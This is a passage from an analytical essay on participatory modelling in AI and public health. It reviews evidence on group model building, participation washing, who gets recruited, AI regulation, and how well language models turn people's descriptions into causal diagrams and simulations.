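*Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* reports a less encouraging result from a controlled experiment. It compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that had no support, looking at the quality of their decisions and what members thought of them. The preliminary finding was "no winners", though members' perceptions differed in some ways.

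Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, reviewed a larger body of evidence, with at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987. They found evidence that the method improves communication and agreement, and some evidence that it does this better than traditional facilitation. This is compatible with the experiment, because a group can communicate better without making a better decision. Nobody had compared the method with other structured ways of defining a problem, so a clinic could not tell from this research whether it needed system dynamics or just a well-planned meeting. McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, wrote that researchers running controlled studies had given little attention to whether causal loop diagrams help people make better decisions.

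Scott and colleagues asked for more objective measures, and Valcourt, Walters and colleagues supplied one in *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting* (2020). They interviewed participants before several community workshops, turned the transcripts into causal loop diagrams and compared these with the diagrams from the workshops. They found that the workshops aligned participants more closely on the factors, the links between them and the feedback.

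This doesn't rely on what people say about their own learning, but it still measures agreement. If the clinic's two patients gave up their link from hard journeys because eighteen staff had never heard of the problem, alignment would increase, even though the map everybody supported would leave out the buses.

Good models also often go unused. Deutsch, Frerichs and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory modeling for high complexity, multi-system issues*, cite several reviews that raise this concern about participatory projects. Their own project began in 2018 and deals with alcohol and drug use during pregnancy among Indigenous women in the Northern Plains of the United States. More than 90 people contributed to diagrams in over 20 sessions, and smaller groups criticised the results in five further three-hour sessions. When Deutsch and colleagues wrote about the project, they were still preparing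 models they could simulate.

They describe a conflict between two of the aims. A diagram that includes everyone's knowledge may become too large for officials to use. Narrowing it down early lets officials follow it, but makes it more likely to repeat what the participants already assumed.

### Does participation make decisions fairer?

An accurate causal map does not guarantee fair decisions. In the lending example, a borrower explained that people default because they have lent money to relatives whom the lender refused. The lender could respond by approving more of those relatives, or by asking applicants whether they support their families and refusing those who do. The second policy would make the lender's predictions more accurate, but it would penalize borrowers for telling the truth.

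To find out whether participation makes machine learning fairer, researchers would have to compare two systems for the same task, one built with help from the people it affects and one built without it. They would also have to judge both systems by an outcome that neither used as its target, such as patients' later health. The machine learning studies in earlier sections don't meet these requirements, mostly because they had no comparable system built without participation.

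None of these studies shows that involving affected people made a system's decisions fairer. Simson and colleagues came closest, because they trained every possible model on the same data. But a builder could have produced the public's favourite model without consulting anyone or changing the data, so the result does not show that consulting people helped.

### Would patients have prevented the health-care bias?

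This leaves the claim by Martin and colleagues that community members could probably have averted the bias in the health-care cost score.

For that to happen, someone in the workshop would have had to mention the barriers to care, and the builders would have had to see that these barriers made their target wrong and then drop it. If these three steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 80 per cent for all three to be more likely than not (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51).

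The first step seems the most likely to hold, because many people could have described such barriers. The last step is the most doubtful, because interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that model builders sometimes keep a target they know is flawed.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias and helped to remove most of it by auditing data, without involving patients. A workshop could not have measured the bias or shown that predicting a count of chronic conditions would select many more Black patients than predicting avoidable costs, although both targets look reasonable. For a builder who already has good records of patients' health, a data audit is probably a better use of the next month than a workshop.

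Supporters of participation can reply that the audit came too late, because hospitals were already using the score and patients had already missed out on places. The audit also depended on somebody suspecting that cost was a bad measure of need, and most of the industry apparently had not. Patients who had put off going to the doctor could have raised that suspicion while the product was still an idea.

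The point about timing is weaker than it looks. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, so it could presumably have run a similar check before it sold the score. Audits come late because companies seldom commission them early, and the same companies might be slow to organise workshops.

The point about suspicion is stronger. Someone has to choose a second measure for an audit to compare with the target. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnosed illness, which misses people who stay away from doctors. Someone who knows such people could at least tell the auditors to look for them.

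Participants can therefore say what might be wrong with the target, and an audit can then establish whether it is wrong and by how much. An audit was possible in the knee-pain study because patients had already answered the right questionnaire. It isn't yet possible where nobody has asked patients the relevant questions, as with those who take two buses.

### When first-hand accounts are wrong

Participants can also be wrong about causes. Suppose a clinic offers an exercise class for back pain, and people join when their pain is at its worst, at 8 out of 10. Their pain usually varies around an average of 5, so a month later most of them feel better whether or not the class helped. Nearly all of them could sincerely report that it did. Asking more participants would not correct the error, because they all joined when their pain was at its worst. The clinic would have to compare them with similar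 people still waiting for a place.

People with different experience can also give conflicting accounts of the same history. In the Florida survey, only respondents who had fished for ten years or less thought bonefish fishing had improved between 2010 and 2015. Those who had fished for more than thirty years rated recent fishing lower than the full group did. Newcomers may have been comparing 2015 with a bad year, while veterans were comparing it with the 1970s. Both groups could be reporting their experience accurately and still disagree about whether the fishery was recovering.

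Scientists and engineers make similar mistakes. Forrester warned that people misjudge how the parts of a system behave together, and his warning also applies to people who design algorithms. It therefore makes sense to test causal claims from any source, starting with those that would change a decision.

Take a claim from the clinic's patients that missed appointments rose from 100 to 160 a month because the city withdrew a bus route. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 appointments a month, 200 of them with people who live along the route. It can compare those people with everyone else:

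| | Missed before | Missed after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the route (200 appointments) | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) | +20 points |
| Elsewhere (800 appointments) | 80 (10%) | 100 (12.5%) | +2.5 points |

If people along the route would otherwise have changed as much as people elsewhere, losing the bus accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points, or 35 of the 60 extra missed appointments. The patients were right about the cause but wrong to blame it for the whole increase. Restoring the bus would still leave the clinic with 25 more missed appointments a month than before.

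Now suppose a receptionist instead blames the clinic's switch from reminder letters to text messages in the same month, since many older patients don't have mobile phones. If the receptionist is right, missed appointments should have risen most among people without mobiles, wherever they live. If those people live mostly along the route, the clinic can look at people on the route who do have mobiles. A large rise among them would support the bus explanation, while a rise only among people without mobiles would support the receptionist's.

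Rival accounts are valuable here because each gives the clinic a reason to look for evidence against the other. If workshop participants had quickly agreed on the bus explanation, they would have had no reason to ask about phones. Agreement is the best-documented benefit of group model building, but here too it can hinder accuracy.

A simulation is a weaker check, but it can rule out some explanations. If the clinic had no records from before the change, it could still calculate that the 200 appointments along the route were too few to explain, say, 300 extra missed ones. In the lending example, a simulation showed how strong the effect of family lending had to be to lower the poorer group's scores. But a simulation cannot show that a cause is real if the modellers built that cause into it, as they did in Catalonia.

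Some of the most important claims are hard to check by any of these methods. A resident may say that neighbours avoid the clinic because staff once reported someone to the immigration authorities. The clinic's records do not include those neighbours, and a survey may miss them for the same reason. The clinic could send interviewers whom the neighbours trust, or change its policy in one area and see whether more people come. Until it tries one of these, it has no good grounds for accepting the claim or for giving the link a weight of zero.

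## When does participation leave people out again?

People who distrust an institution or cannot take time off work may be missing both from its records and from the meetings meant to correct them. The neighbours who avoid the clinic, for example, are unlikely to come to its workshop. Critics of participatory AI also object that an organisation can listen to the people who do come, change very little and then cite the meetings as proof that its model is fair.

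Most of these critics want better participation, not less of it. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and William Isaac helped write both the 2020 proposal for community based system dynamics and *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), which warns that organisations can use participation to get what they want.

### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three forms of participation. In participation as work, people produce or correct the data that a model needs. They do this when they label images for a few cents each, use a map on their phone, or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Many don't know they are doing it, and most are unpaid and have no say in what the model is for. By this definition, the patients whose insurance claims were used to train the health-care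 cost score had already participated in it.

In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short-term project and then move on. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which designers and affected people try to deal with the causes of harm, for example by creating ways to seek redress.

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which people's involvement makes a decision look legitimate even though they had no power to change it. Consultation is especially prone to this. Some cities require a participation workshop before they approve a building project, and experts can hold the workshop, get the permit and ignore what residents said.

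Researchers disagree about whether unknowing work should count as participation. Birhane and colleagues think people participate only if they know they are doing so. Sloane and colleagues include unknowing work because this draws attention to what companies owe the people whose data they use, such as consent and payment. But a company can owe people those things without having involved them, and this wider definition would let it describe almost any model as participatory.

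Their argument about scale is stronger. A software company makes money by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, whereas participation has to start again in each place. A workshop in one city may therefore lend credibility to a product that the company sells in fifty others. One reply is that some causes are the same in many places. The bias in the cost score appeared at one hospital and again in the manufacturer's own data. What patients at the first hospital knew about barriers to care would therefore probably have been useful elsewhere, although knowledge of the bus routes would not have been.

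Sloane and colleagues also say that commercial pressures appear to make it impossible for companies to design genuinely just machine-learning products. That may be true in their demanding sense of justice, but companies can still make a product much less unfair, as the manufacturer of the cost score did when it changed the target.

### How much can participants change?

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues looked at how much influence participants actually get. They read 80 research articles about AI systems designed with stakeholders' help and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

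| What happened in the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The project went back to the same people at least once | 18 |
| Participants helped decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its inputs or what it optimised | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
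| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

Most participants could comment on how a system presented its results but not on how it produced them. In such a project, patients could have told a hospital that its risk score was hard to read, but not that cost was a poor measure of need.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Delgado and colleagues searched for articles about the design of AI systems, and a group that rejected AI at its first meeting would probably not have led to such an article. The search does not explain why so few participants had a say in the model, because projects that went ahead could still have given them a say.

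Some of the researchers interviewed defended limited participation. One said that "participatory" could mean two hours of somebody's time, but that this was better than nothing. It often is, since a patient needs only a minute to mention the buses. But if a hospital uses those two hours to replace an audit of its model, patients may be worse off than if nobody had asked them.

Participation can leave out the people a system affects when companies consult stakeholders for commercial reasons. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from governments, charities and international bodies, which recommend involving stakeholders to shift power towards affected communities, anticipate risks and let the public scrutinise systems. They then surveyed 130 people who develop AI, interviewed ten of them, and found that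 developers mostly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules. The sample was not random, and 99 of the 130 came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, but the finding is plausible. A company that sells a risk score to hospitals, for example, can consult its customers thoroughly without meeting a patient.

Birhane and colleagues place these problems in a longer history. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs, whose participation made colonial rule look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues also quote Sherry Arnstein, who ranked types of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they gave people. Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

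Arnstein's warning is too sweeping if the aim is to find missing causes. The young people with arthritis had no authority over the researchers who consulted them, but they influenced which model the researchers chose because the researchers wanted to know what they thought. The warning applies much better to an organisation that would lose money or damage its reputation by acting on what it hears.

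### Who gets into the workshop?

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Most recruited either the people who would use the system or the people who supplied and labelled its data. The users of a hospital's risk score, for example, are the staff who read it. One project built a tool for healthcare workers and left out patients, who were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool.

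Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on people they already knew. One regretted leaving out a whole group of stakeholders, but including them would have meant ethics approvals and other formalities that could have added years to the project. Another pointed out that communities remember how a university has treated them, so an unanswered email may be a refusal.

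Some projects ask others to stand in for people they can't reach. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an educational AI project that asked teachers to think as if they were children. Teachers know a lot about children, but they are unlikely to know what children hide from them.

Even a perfectly fair invitation can miss a cause that few people know about. Suppose that 5 per cent of a clinic's patients know why their neighbours stay away, and that the clinic picks ten patients at random. The chance of getting at least one who knows is:

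1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To raise the chance to 90 per cent, the clinic would need 45 patients, far too many for one workshop. If the patients who know are half as likely as others to accept the invitation, the chance with ten participants falls to 23 per cent.

The clinic would do better to look for such people deliberately, though critics might then call its workshop unrepresentative. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that "representative" has several meanings. A group can match the population's proportions, or it can cover the full range of people. A person can also represent others by having the authority to speak for them. A workshop meant to find missing causes needs coverage, so it does not matter if bus passengers are over-represented. Proportions matter more when the participants vote on who should get help first. Neither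 kind of group has the authority to consent to a model on behalf of everyone else.

Attending is also harder for some people than for others. A salaried health official can attend a two-day workshop as part of the job, but a cleaner paid by the hour may lose two days' wages, and someone who looks after a parent may have to find a replacement. The more accurately the clinic's model is meant to represent such people, the more important it is that they attend.

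### Framing and consensus

Even when people are invited to take part, the organisers may already have decided what they will discuss. Gatzweiler, Antonaccio and Rutirasiri (2023), in *A Constructive Approach to Participatory Computerised Modelling*, describe an exercise they observed that aimed to help health facilities and communities use their resources well in an infectious disease outbreak. The organisers wanted to build an agent-based model. They spoke of "citizens" and "stakeholders", but the community did not get to define its own problem. Participants supplied data on their behaviour, and computer scientists then built the model without them. People in such projects often justify this by saying that participants lack the skills to build a computer model.

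Gatzweiler and colleagues were particularly worried about the rules the simulated people would follow. In agent-based models, simulated people typically look after their own interests, whereas real people may share what they have in an emergency. A model with the wrong rule could produce a recommendation to guard supplies that neighbours would have handed out themselves. The participants could have corrected the rule if they had seen it.

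This short article doesn't name the project, report what the participants thought or show the finished model. It usefully describes how an exercise can go wrong, but it cannot show how often that happens.

Gatzweiler and colleagues also warn against opening a workshop with a ready-made model, because it may influence everything the group says afterwards. The modellers in Albany opened with an oversimplified one to provoke objections, but their participants were researchers. Patients may be less willing to tell a hospital's engineers that the diagram is wrong, so starting with a blank sheet of paper is safer for a new group.

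A group that wants to agree can also leave a cause out of its model. MacLeod and Nagatsu (2023), in *Participatory Modeling in Sustainability Science*, argue that groups aiming for consensus may reach whatever conclusion the first few comments lead to, and might have reached another on a different day. Participants whose interests conflict may also have reason to misstate what they believe. For example, a fisherman who expects the model to be used to set quotas has an incentive to overstate how many fish there are. Facilitators can reduce the influence of early comments by collecting individual maps before any discussion, although averaging the maps can then dilute what a minority knows. Misstatements are harder to prevent, because people can also exaggerate in private.

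### What modellers do afterwards

Milsom, Tomoaia-Cotisel and colleagues (2023), in *Using System Dynamics to Understand Transnational Corporate Power*, studied why South Africa had been slow to adopt policies against unhealthy diets. They chose private interviews over group model building because the subject was very political and the participants had unequal power, so they might not have spoken frankly in a group. The researchers turned each interview into a causal loop diagram and then combined the diagrams.

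| Group | Invited | Interviewed | Used in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Health attachés at embassies | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Department of Trade and Industry | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Treasury and Department of Agriculture | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Charities, civil society and intergovernmental bodies | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Academics | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Food industry | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 29 | 25 |

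The model is about the power of food companies, but it uses nothing that the two industry representatives said. The researchers left out four interviews, including both with industry, because they contained no explanations that could go into a causal diagram. That may well be true, since a company's regulatory expert has little reason to explain how the company exerts its influence. But the account of corporate influence therefore comes mainly from officials, more than half of them in the health department, and from academics and campaigners.

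Milsom and colleagues report other limits. Despite many attempts, they could not get interviews with ministers or the most senior officials. Some participants may have slanted their answers or kept quiet about causes for political reasons. One researcher did the interviewing, coding and model building, which made the work consistent but left more room for that person's biases.

Their paper is also unusually clear about the choices modellers make after the participants leave. When two people disagreed about a link, which was rare, the researchers accepted the view of whoever had the closest experience of that part of the system. This protects a minority better than averaging does, but the modeller decides whose experience is closest. The researchers also added a link that health officials had not specifically stated, from rising rates of diet-related disease to greater official concern about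 nutrition. Two more variables and nine links came from published research.

To keep the diagram readable, they removed links that were not part of a feedback loop. This is a reasonable way to simplify a system dynamics model, but it would have served the clinic badly. In the patient's map of missed appointments, nothing leads back to hard journeys, so they are not part of any loop. Pruning would delete them and leave only the loop between missed appointments and trust. The clinic would learn that it should stop telling patients off, but not that the buses were a problem, even though no one had disputed this.

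Milsom and colleagues took the model back to eight of the participants in 90-minute sessions, encouraged them to look for flaws and removed whatever the participants rejected. This is a good check on what modellers have added but a less reliable one on what they have deleted, because people find it easier to object to a wrong arrow than to notice a missing one. Modellers could also give participants a list of every deleted link.

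### Omitted or opposed

Mills and Sætra, in *Algorithms in the room* (2025), distinguish two reasons decision makers leave out a group's views. Some views are "omitted, but not opposed". Decision makers miss these because they have limited time and attention and tend to rely on whatever comes to mind easily. A manager who drives to work may never think about buses but would gladly consider them if someone mentioned them. Other views are "opposed, whether omitted or not". Decision makers would reject these even if they understood them perfectly, because acting on them would be expensive, conflict with their goals or force them to admit a mistake.

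Better information can solve the first problem but does little for the second. Suppose patients tell the clinic about the buses and about the neighbours who fear that staff will report them to the immigration authorities. The clinic buys a minibus but does nothing about the reporting, because its director supports the policy or fears a row with the government. A second workshop on the reporting would only repeat what the director already knows.

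Mills and Sætra developed the distinction from older theories of how organisations and governments make decisions, and did not test it on a set of cases, but it fits several of those already described. The manufacturer of the cost score helped to change it after researchers showed what was wrong, so it had probably left out the barriers that Black patients faced without being opposed to including them. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check after its Participation Council had plainly told it to stop. The data scientists who knew that a target was flawed and used it anyway fall in between, because they did not object to a better target but lacked the data for one.

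Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two kinds of omission apart, because an organisation that opposes a group's view has an incentive to say it overlooked that view. How the organisation acts after hearing the view is better evidence than its explanation.

Information can still matter in the second case if it reaches someone with power over the decision maker, as the study of the cost score reached New York's regulators. A causal map that a clinic's director ignores might persuade a regulator, a journalist or a court. That is a reason to let participants keep and publish their own map. A contract with the clinic could prevent them from doing so.

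### Does participation make a model more neutral?

Modellers cannot avoid value judgements. A team that builds a model to detect stigmatising tweets has to decide whether missing one is worse than flagging a harmless one, and they cannot settle that with data. Many philosophers think science cannot achieve the value-free ideal, which is to keep such judgements out of science. Participatory modelling reduces the influence of the modellers' own values by having the people affected help to choose the goals and assumptions.

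MacLeod and Nagatsu examine this idea using a project on a razor clam fishery in Thailand. Fishermen and local officials played a game about harvesting clams, discussed what had happened and proposed rules, such as quotas and closing parts of the fishery in rotation. The researchers then tried out the proposals in an agent-based model. The fishermen did not want any area to stay closed for too long, which shaped what the group explored next. The participants also noticed that fishermen from another village who harvested in the same area had been left out, and suggested inviting them.

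MacLeod and Nagatsu accept that participatory modelling limits the influence of the modellers' values to some extent, but they think it makes the results less reliable. Modellers are supposed to choose the type of model that suits the participants' goals, yet they tend to reuse the one they know. They also keep models simple so that everybody can follow them, which can make predictions less accurate. Usually nobody repeats the exercise with a different team or type of model, so nobody knows whether the group would reach the same conclusion again. Participants may still feel bound by the result because it came from a scientific model. MacLeod and Nagatsu therefore recommend that, for complex and uncertain problems, scientists sometimes keep their work separate from decisions about how to use it.

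Supporters of participation can reply that there was no correct answer to reproduce, because the group set out to create an agreement. This holds for questions of value, since two groups of fishermen can disagree about how long a closure is tolerable without either being wrong. But there is a correct answer to how many clams will be left in five years, and people consult models for this kind of question.

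A better reply is that models built by experts alone have many of the same faults. Experts also favour familiar tools, and different teams often get different answers. MacLeod and Nagatsu do not compare the two approaches, so their work shows that participatory models can be unreliable, but not that they are less reliable than models built without participants. Researchers could test this by having several teams model the same fishery, some with participants and some without, and comparing the predictions with later catches.

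Participation replaces some of the modellers' values with those of the people who turned up, so it does not make a model neutral. If nobody had invited the second village, the model would have favoured the first, and the fishermen's involvement would have made this harder to see.

### What might help

One remedy for poor recruitment is to go where people already are. *Community-based system dynamics modeling of sensitive public health issues*, by Deutsch, Lustfield and Jalali, describes a project on alcohol misuse and partner violence among Indigenous women in the Northern Plains. The researchers worked with a religious centre for women returning to the community, a treatment centre for pregnant women and mothers, and a domestic violence shelter. At each one they shared a meal with the clients, explained why the subject mattered to them personally and answered questions. They then held one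 90-minute session, open to any client who could come, and collected no names. Five women took part in the first group, 20 in the second and four in the third.

Together the groups named 35 variables, 23 of which came from only one group. Leaving out one of the three sessions would therefore have lost about eight variables on average. Inviting one or two people to speak for everyone with personal experience, as is usual, would probably have lost many more. *Community-based system dynamics modelling of stigmatized public health issues*, the journal version, also reports few similarities between the three models.

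These differences may not all come from participants' different experiences. Each organisation had only one session, and an informal conversation could easily have gone differently on another day. Two sessions at the same shelter would have shown how much groups with similar backgrounds differ. Recruiting through partner organisations also leaves people out again, because these organisations can only introduce researchers to women who have already sought or received help. A woman whose partner does not let her leave the house is missing from both the shelter's records and its sessions.

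Another remedy is to tell people what happened to their ideas. Vriens, Valkenburg and colleagues (*Stakeholder Experiences in Participatory Mental Health Model Development*, 2026) asked 43 people about helping to develop a model of young people's mental health in the Netherlands. Some had experienced mental health problems, and others were young adults, professionals or researchers. Several of those with personal experience felt that the model was partly theirs. One contrasted it with projects where "all that is left is to add the stamp". But professionals and researchers complained that they could not see how the team had used their contributions or why it had made certain choices. Vriens and colleagues recommend a report after every round that lists what people said and what the team did with it. This is sensible and would take little effort, though they have not yet tested it.

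*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a record of people's contributions and their influence that would stay with a system over time and across suppliers. A ledger would make participation-washing easier to detect, since anyone could see when a company had consulted people but changed nothing, though someone would still need the power to act on what it showed.

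Payment is more controversial. Sloane and colleagues want people to be paid for their work, while Gatzweiler and colleagues would prefer relationships strong enough that nobody needs a financial incentive to take part. Unpaid participation is an attractive ideal, but it favours people who can afford to work for nothing. Paying people also does not have to mean buying their agreement, provided they get the same amount whatever they say.

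In the Dutch study, attendance fell from 37 people in the first round to 21 in the second and 12 in the third. Vriens and colleagues suggest that including young adults and people with personal experience may have added to the drop-out, because such groups can be harder to retain. But professionals and researchers dropped out at a higher rate, falling from 22 to 5, while the other two groups fell from 15 to 7. Those two groups received gift vouchers and travel costs for sessions held in person. The payment may have helped retain them, but they also said they enjoyed the sessions more, and the numbers are too small to separate the two explanations.

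None of these remedies helps people who think the system should not exist. They need a right to reject it. Sloane and colleagues want individuals to be able to opt out, which protects their privacy but can leave them out of the model again. If patients who distrust a hospital withdraw their records, the hospital's model will be based on even less data about them, and the hospital may still use it to decide what care they get.

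A collective right to veto a system avoids this, because a vetoed system isn't used on anyone. The work already done can still be useful. Kim and colleagues heard about a non-profit centre that decided not to use a finished algorithm in its daily work but still benefited from the research behind it. It is hard to decide who should hold the veto, though, because residents who attend meetings might block an outreach model that would have helped people who never attend. A veto makes the most sense where a system can impose serious burdens on people, as a fraud model can, and where those people have their own organisation to speak for them. None of these studies compares projects with and without a veto, so the case for one rests more on principle than on results.

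### What obliges an institution to ask?

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that use credit scoring, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must state which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what they will do if it does. They don't have to consult those groups, and the Act's preamble says only that they could involve representatives of the people affected, where appropriate. A lender could therefore complete the assessment without speaking to any borrowers, and would probably leave out harms it had not thought of. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

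Kallina and colleagues quote another passage of the Act, which calls for "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in design. The passage comes from the chapter on codes of conduct, which are voluntary.

A legal duty to consult can also help the wrong people. South Africa's constitution requires policymakers to engage with everyone who has an interest in a policy, and Milsom and colleagues note that this includes the food industry. A company can send lawyers and economists to every meeting, while people with diabetes have to make time to attend. By contrast, an international treaty obliges governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. A duty to consult affected people would need a definition of who counts as affected, or the best-funded stakeholders would benefit most.

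*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities should set aside money to involve people in commissioning and buying a system, as well as asking for feedback once it is running. Early involvement matters because a city that has signed a contract has a financial reason to dismiss objections, and so comes to oppose views it had previously overlooked.

Interviews in Britain suggest why public bodies hesitate to involve the public. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and participation specialists with experience of central government, focusing on education and justice. She first asked them to complete a story about a hypothetical case, to help them speak candidly. Most described a culture of avoiding risk, in which colleagues feared what would happen if they opened their work to the public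 and the press. They also said that budgets and deadlines reflected how little senior staff valued public engagement. But they saw the government's push for AI as a chance to make public engagement more normal.

Eight people cannot represent the whole civil service, and Connected by Data campaigns for more public involvement. Its recommendations include realistic budgets, specialist staff, independent evaluation and career rewards for officials who involve the public well. It also wants to make departments more aware of the benefits, which should help with officials who have never considered asking the public. Officials who fear bad publicity already have some idea of what the public would say, and are unlikely to ask unless they are required to.

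## Can generative AI supply the missing perspectives?

Officials who find it slow or risky to consult the public may be tempted to consult a large language model instead. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of it, and well-known examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In participatory modelling, it can either help patients build a model of their clinic or take the patients' place by simulating their answers.

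### Drawing a diagram from someone's words

Suppose a patient says, "They told me off for missing an appointment, so now I put off going." To turn this into a causal loop diagram, a language model identifies the variables and assigns each arrow a direction and a sign. Missed appointments lead to more telling-off (+), which lowers trust (−), and lower trust leads to more missed appointments (−). The model returns these links as a list, and another program draws them.

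*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested language models on 53 tasks of this kind. In 24 of them, the model had to turn a written description into a full diagram, and it passed only if every required variable, arrow and sign matched the answer key.

| Model | Diagram from text (24) | Following instructions (18) | Updating a diagram (8) | Causal reasoning (3) | Total (53) |
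|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

All of these models now have successors, which probably do better. Progress has been quick. Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, mention a 2024 bot that found only about 60 per cent of the links in experts' diagrams, though on a different test.

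The remaining errors matter in a workshop. Every model had trouble with one test because its text left out a step between cause and effect. People often leave out such steps when they talk, as the patient above did by never using the word "trust". When a task limited the number of links, 33 per cent of the time models running on companies' servers added links that did not belong. Such a link might lead a clinic to attribute to its patients a cause that none of them had mentioned.

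Patients could catch such errors if the software showed which of their words each arrow was based on. In *AI for System Dynamics*, Muthiah, Turan and El Sawah reviewed thirteen studies of AI in modelling and found only one that offered this kind of explanation. Few let users correct the result along the way. One of the thirteen merged diagrams from community workshops by matching factors with similar meanings. This could save a lot of work, but it could also erase distinctions, as when researchers matched "able to give birth at home" with a good delivery.

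A clinic may also be unwilling to send patients' words to an outside company. The best model that Leitch ran on a local computer passed 77 per cent of the tests, but it completed only one of the eight updates. Workshops revise their diagrams constantly, so this is a considerable weakness.

Leitch's passages already contained the causes the models had to find. High scores therefore show that a language model can record what people say, which is useful when the modeller is busy or has hundreds of pages of interviews. They don't show that it would identify causes nobody mentioned. In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) describe an effort to set benchmarks for human-centred modelling more broadly, on the principle that AI tools should complement human expertise.

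### Finding and explaining models

Language models can also translate diagrams into plain words. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) describes a Google platform that translates in both directions. Donald Martin also led the 2020 proposal to use community based system dynamics in machine learning. Few people can read the diagrams, a practical obstacle to that proposal that the platform addresses.

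The platform stores research papers and system dynamics models, sorted by topic and by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A user can search for a subject, open a diagram and ask a chatbot about it. The user can also describe a problem and have the chatbot draft a new diagram. The platform reads pictures of existing diagrams by prompting Gemini to list the variables, arrows and loops and explain how it identified them.

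The paper gives test results for the program that sorts papers by goal, but none for the chatbot. Of the labels the program assigned, 86 per cent were right, but it found only 67 per cent of the labels it should have assigned, so someone browsing by goal would miss many relevant papers. It is more important to know whether residents understand a diagram better after talking to the chatbot, or could spot a mistake in its explanation.

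Sethi and colleagues also want machine-learning developers to use the collection to learn what communities already know. This would help developers who have never thought to read the research on access to care. But the collection can only include communities that somebody has already worked with and written about.

### From a description to a simulation

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, went as far as working code. They used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant in four steps:

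1. Turn a description of the problem into variables, equations and goals.
2. Work out how different groups see the problem and what each can decide.
3. Combine the groups' versions into one model.
4. Write the model as a computer program.

The researchers checked the result after each step and asked for corrections. They tried this on two invented problems, one about a polluted lake and one about a wind-power company selling electricity.

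In the lake problem, a town's farms and factories emit pollution. The lake removes some of it each year, but pollution already in the lake also adds to itself. Above a certain level, this recycling outpaces removal and the lake is ruined. Write X for the pollution in the lake, b for the removal rate and q for a number that controls the recycling. The threshold is the lower positive value of X at which the two are equal:

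X^q ÷ (1 + X^q) = b × X

With q = 2 and b = 0.42, the threshold is about 0.54. If the lake removes pollution more slowly, with b = 0.35, the threshold falls to about 0.41. In the run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, ChatGPT at first treated the threshold as a fixed number. A planner who kept it at 0.54 while testing slower removal would think a lake at 0.50 was safe when it had already passed the point of no return. One correction fixed this, but the program then needed three more, including one for a search that failed to find the threshold.

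The electricity problem shows how much the result depends on the initial description. The researchers wanted a model with 29 components. Over four runs, ChatGPT found an average of 28 from a full description and 8 from a brief one. Most of the components it missed with the brief description were quantities it could hardly have guessed, but it also left out the penalty for delivering less electricity than promised, which is central to the risk of selling wind power. The researchers had to supply the missing information, so the first step took an average of 4.5 rounds of correction, compared with 0.8 for the full description.

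Pei and colleagues suggest that a language model could also point out groups that planners have overlooked. Their experiment did not test this, because they told ChatGPT which two groups to include. In the lake problem, one was the "local community", which ChatGPT took to mean industry and agriculture that profit from polluting. Its version of the problem includes no separate goals for people who fish in the lake or drink from it.

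The researchers also chose not to use ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a more deliberative version, partly because it kept adding components that were not in the description. This was sensible for an experiment that measured agreement with a known answer. A group looking for missing causes might prefer the Thinking version and discuss each addition, since some could be causes that everyone had forgotten.

### The case for simulated participants

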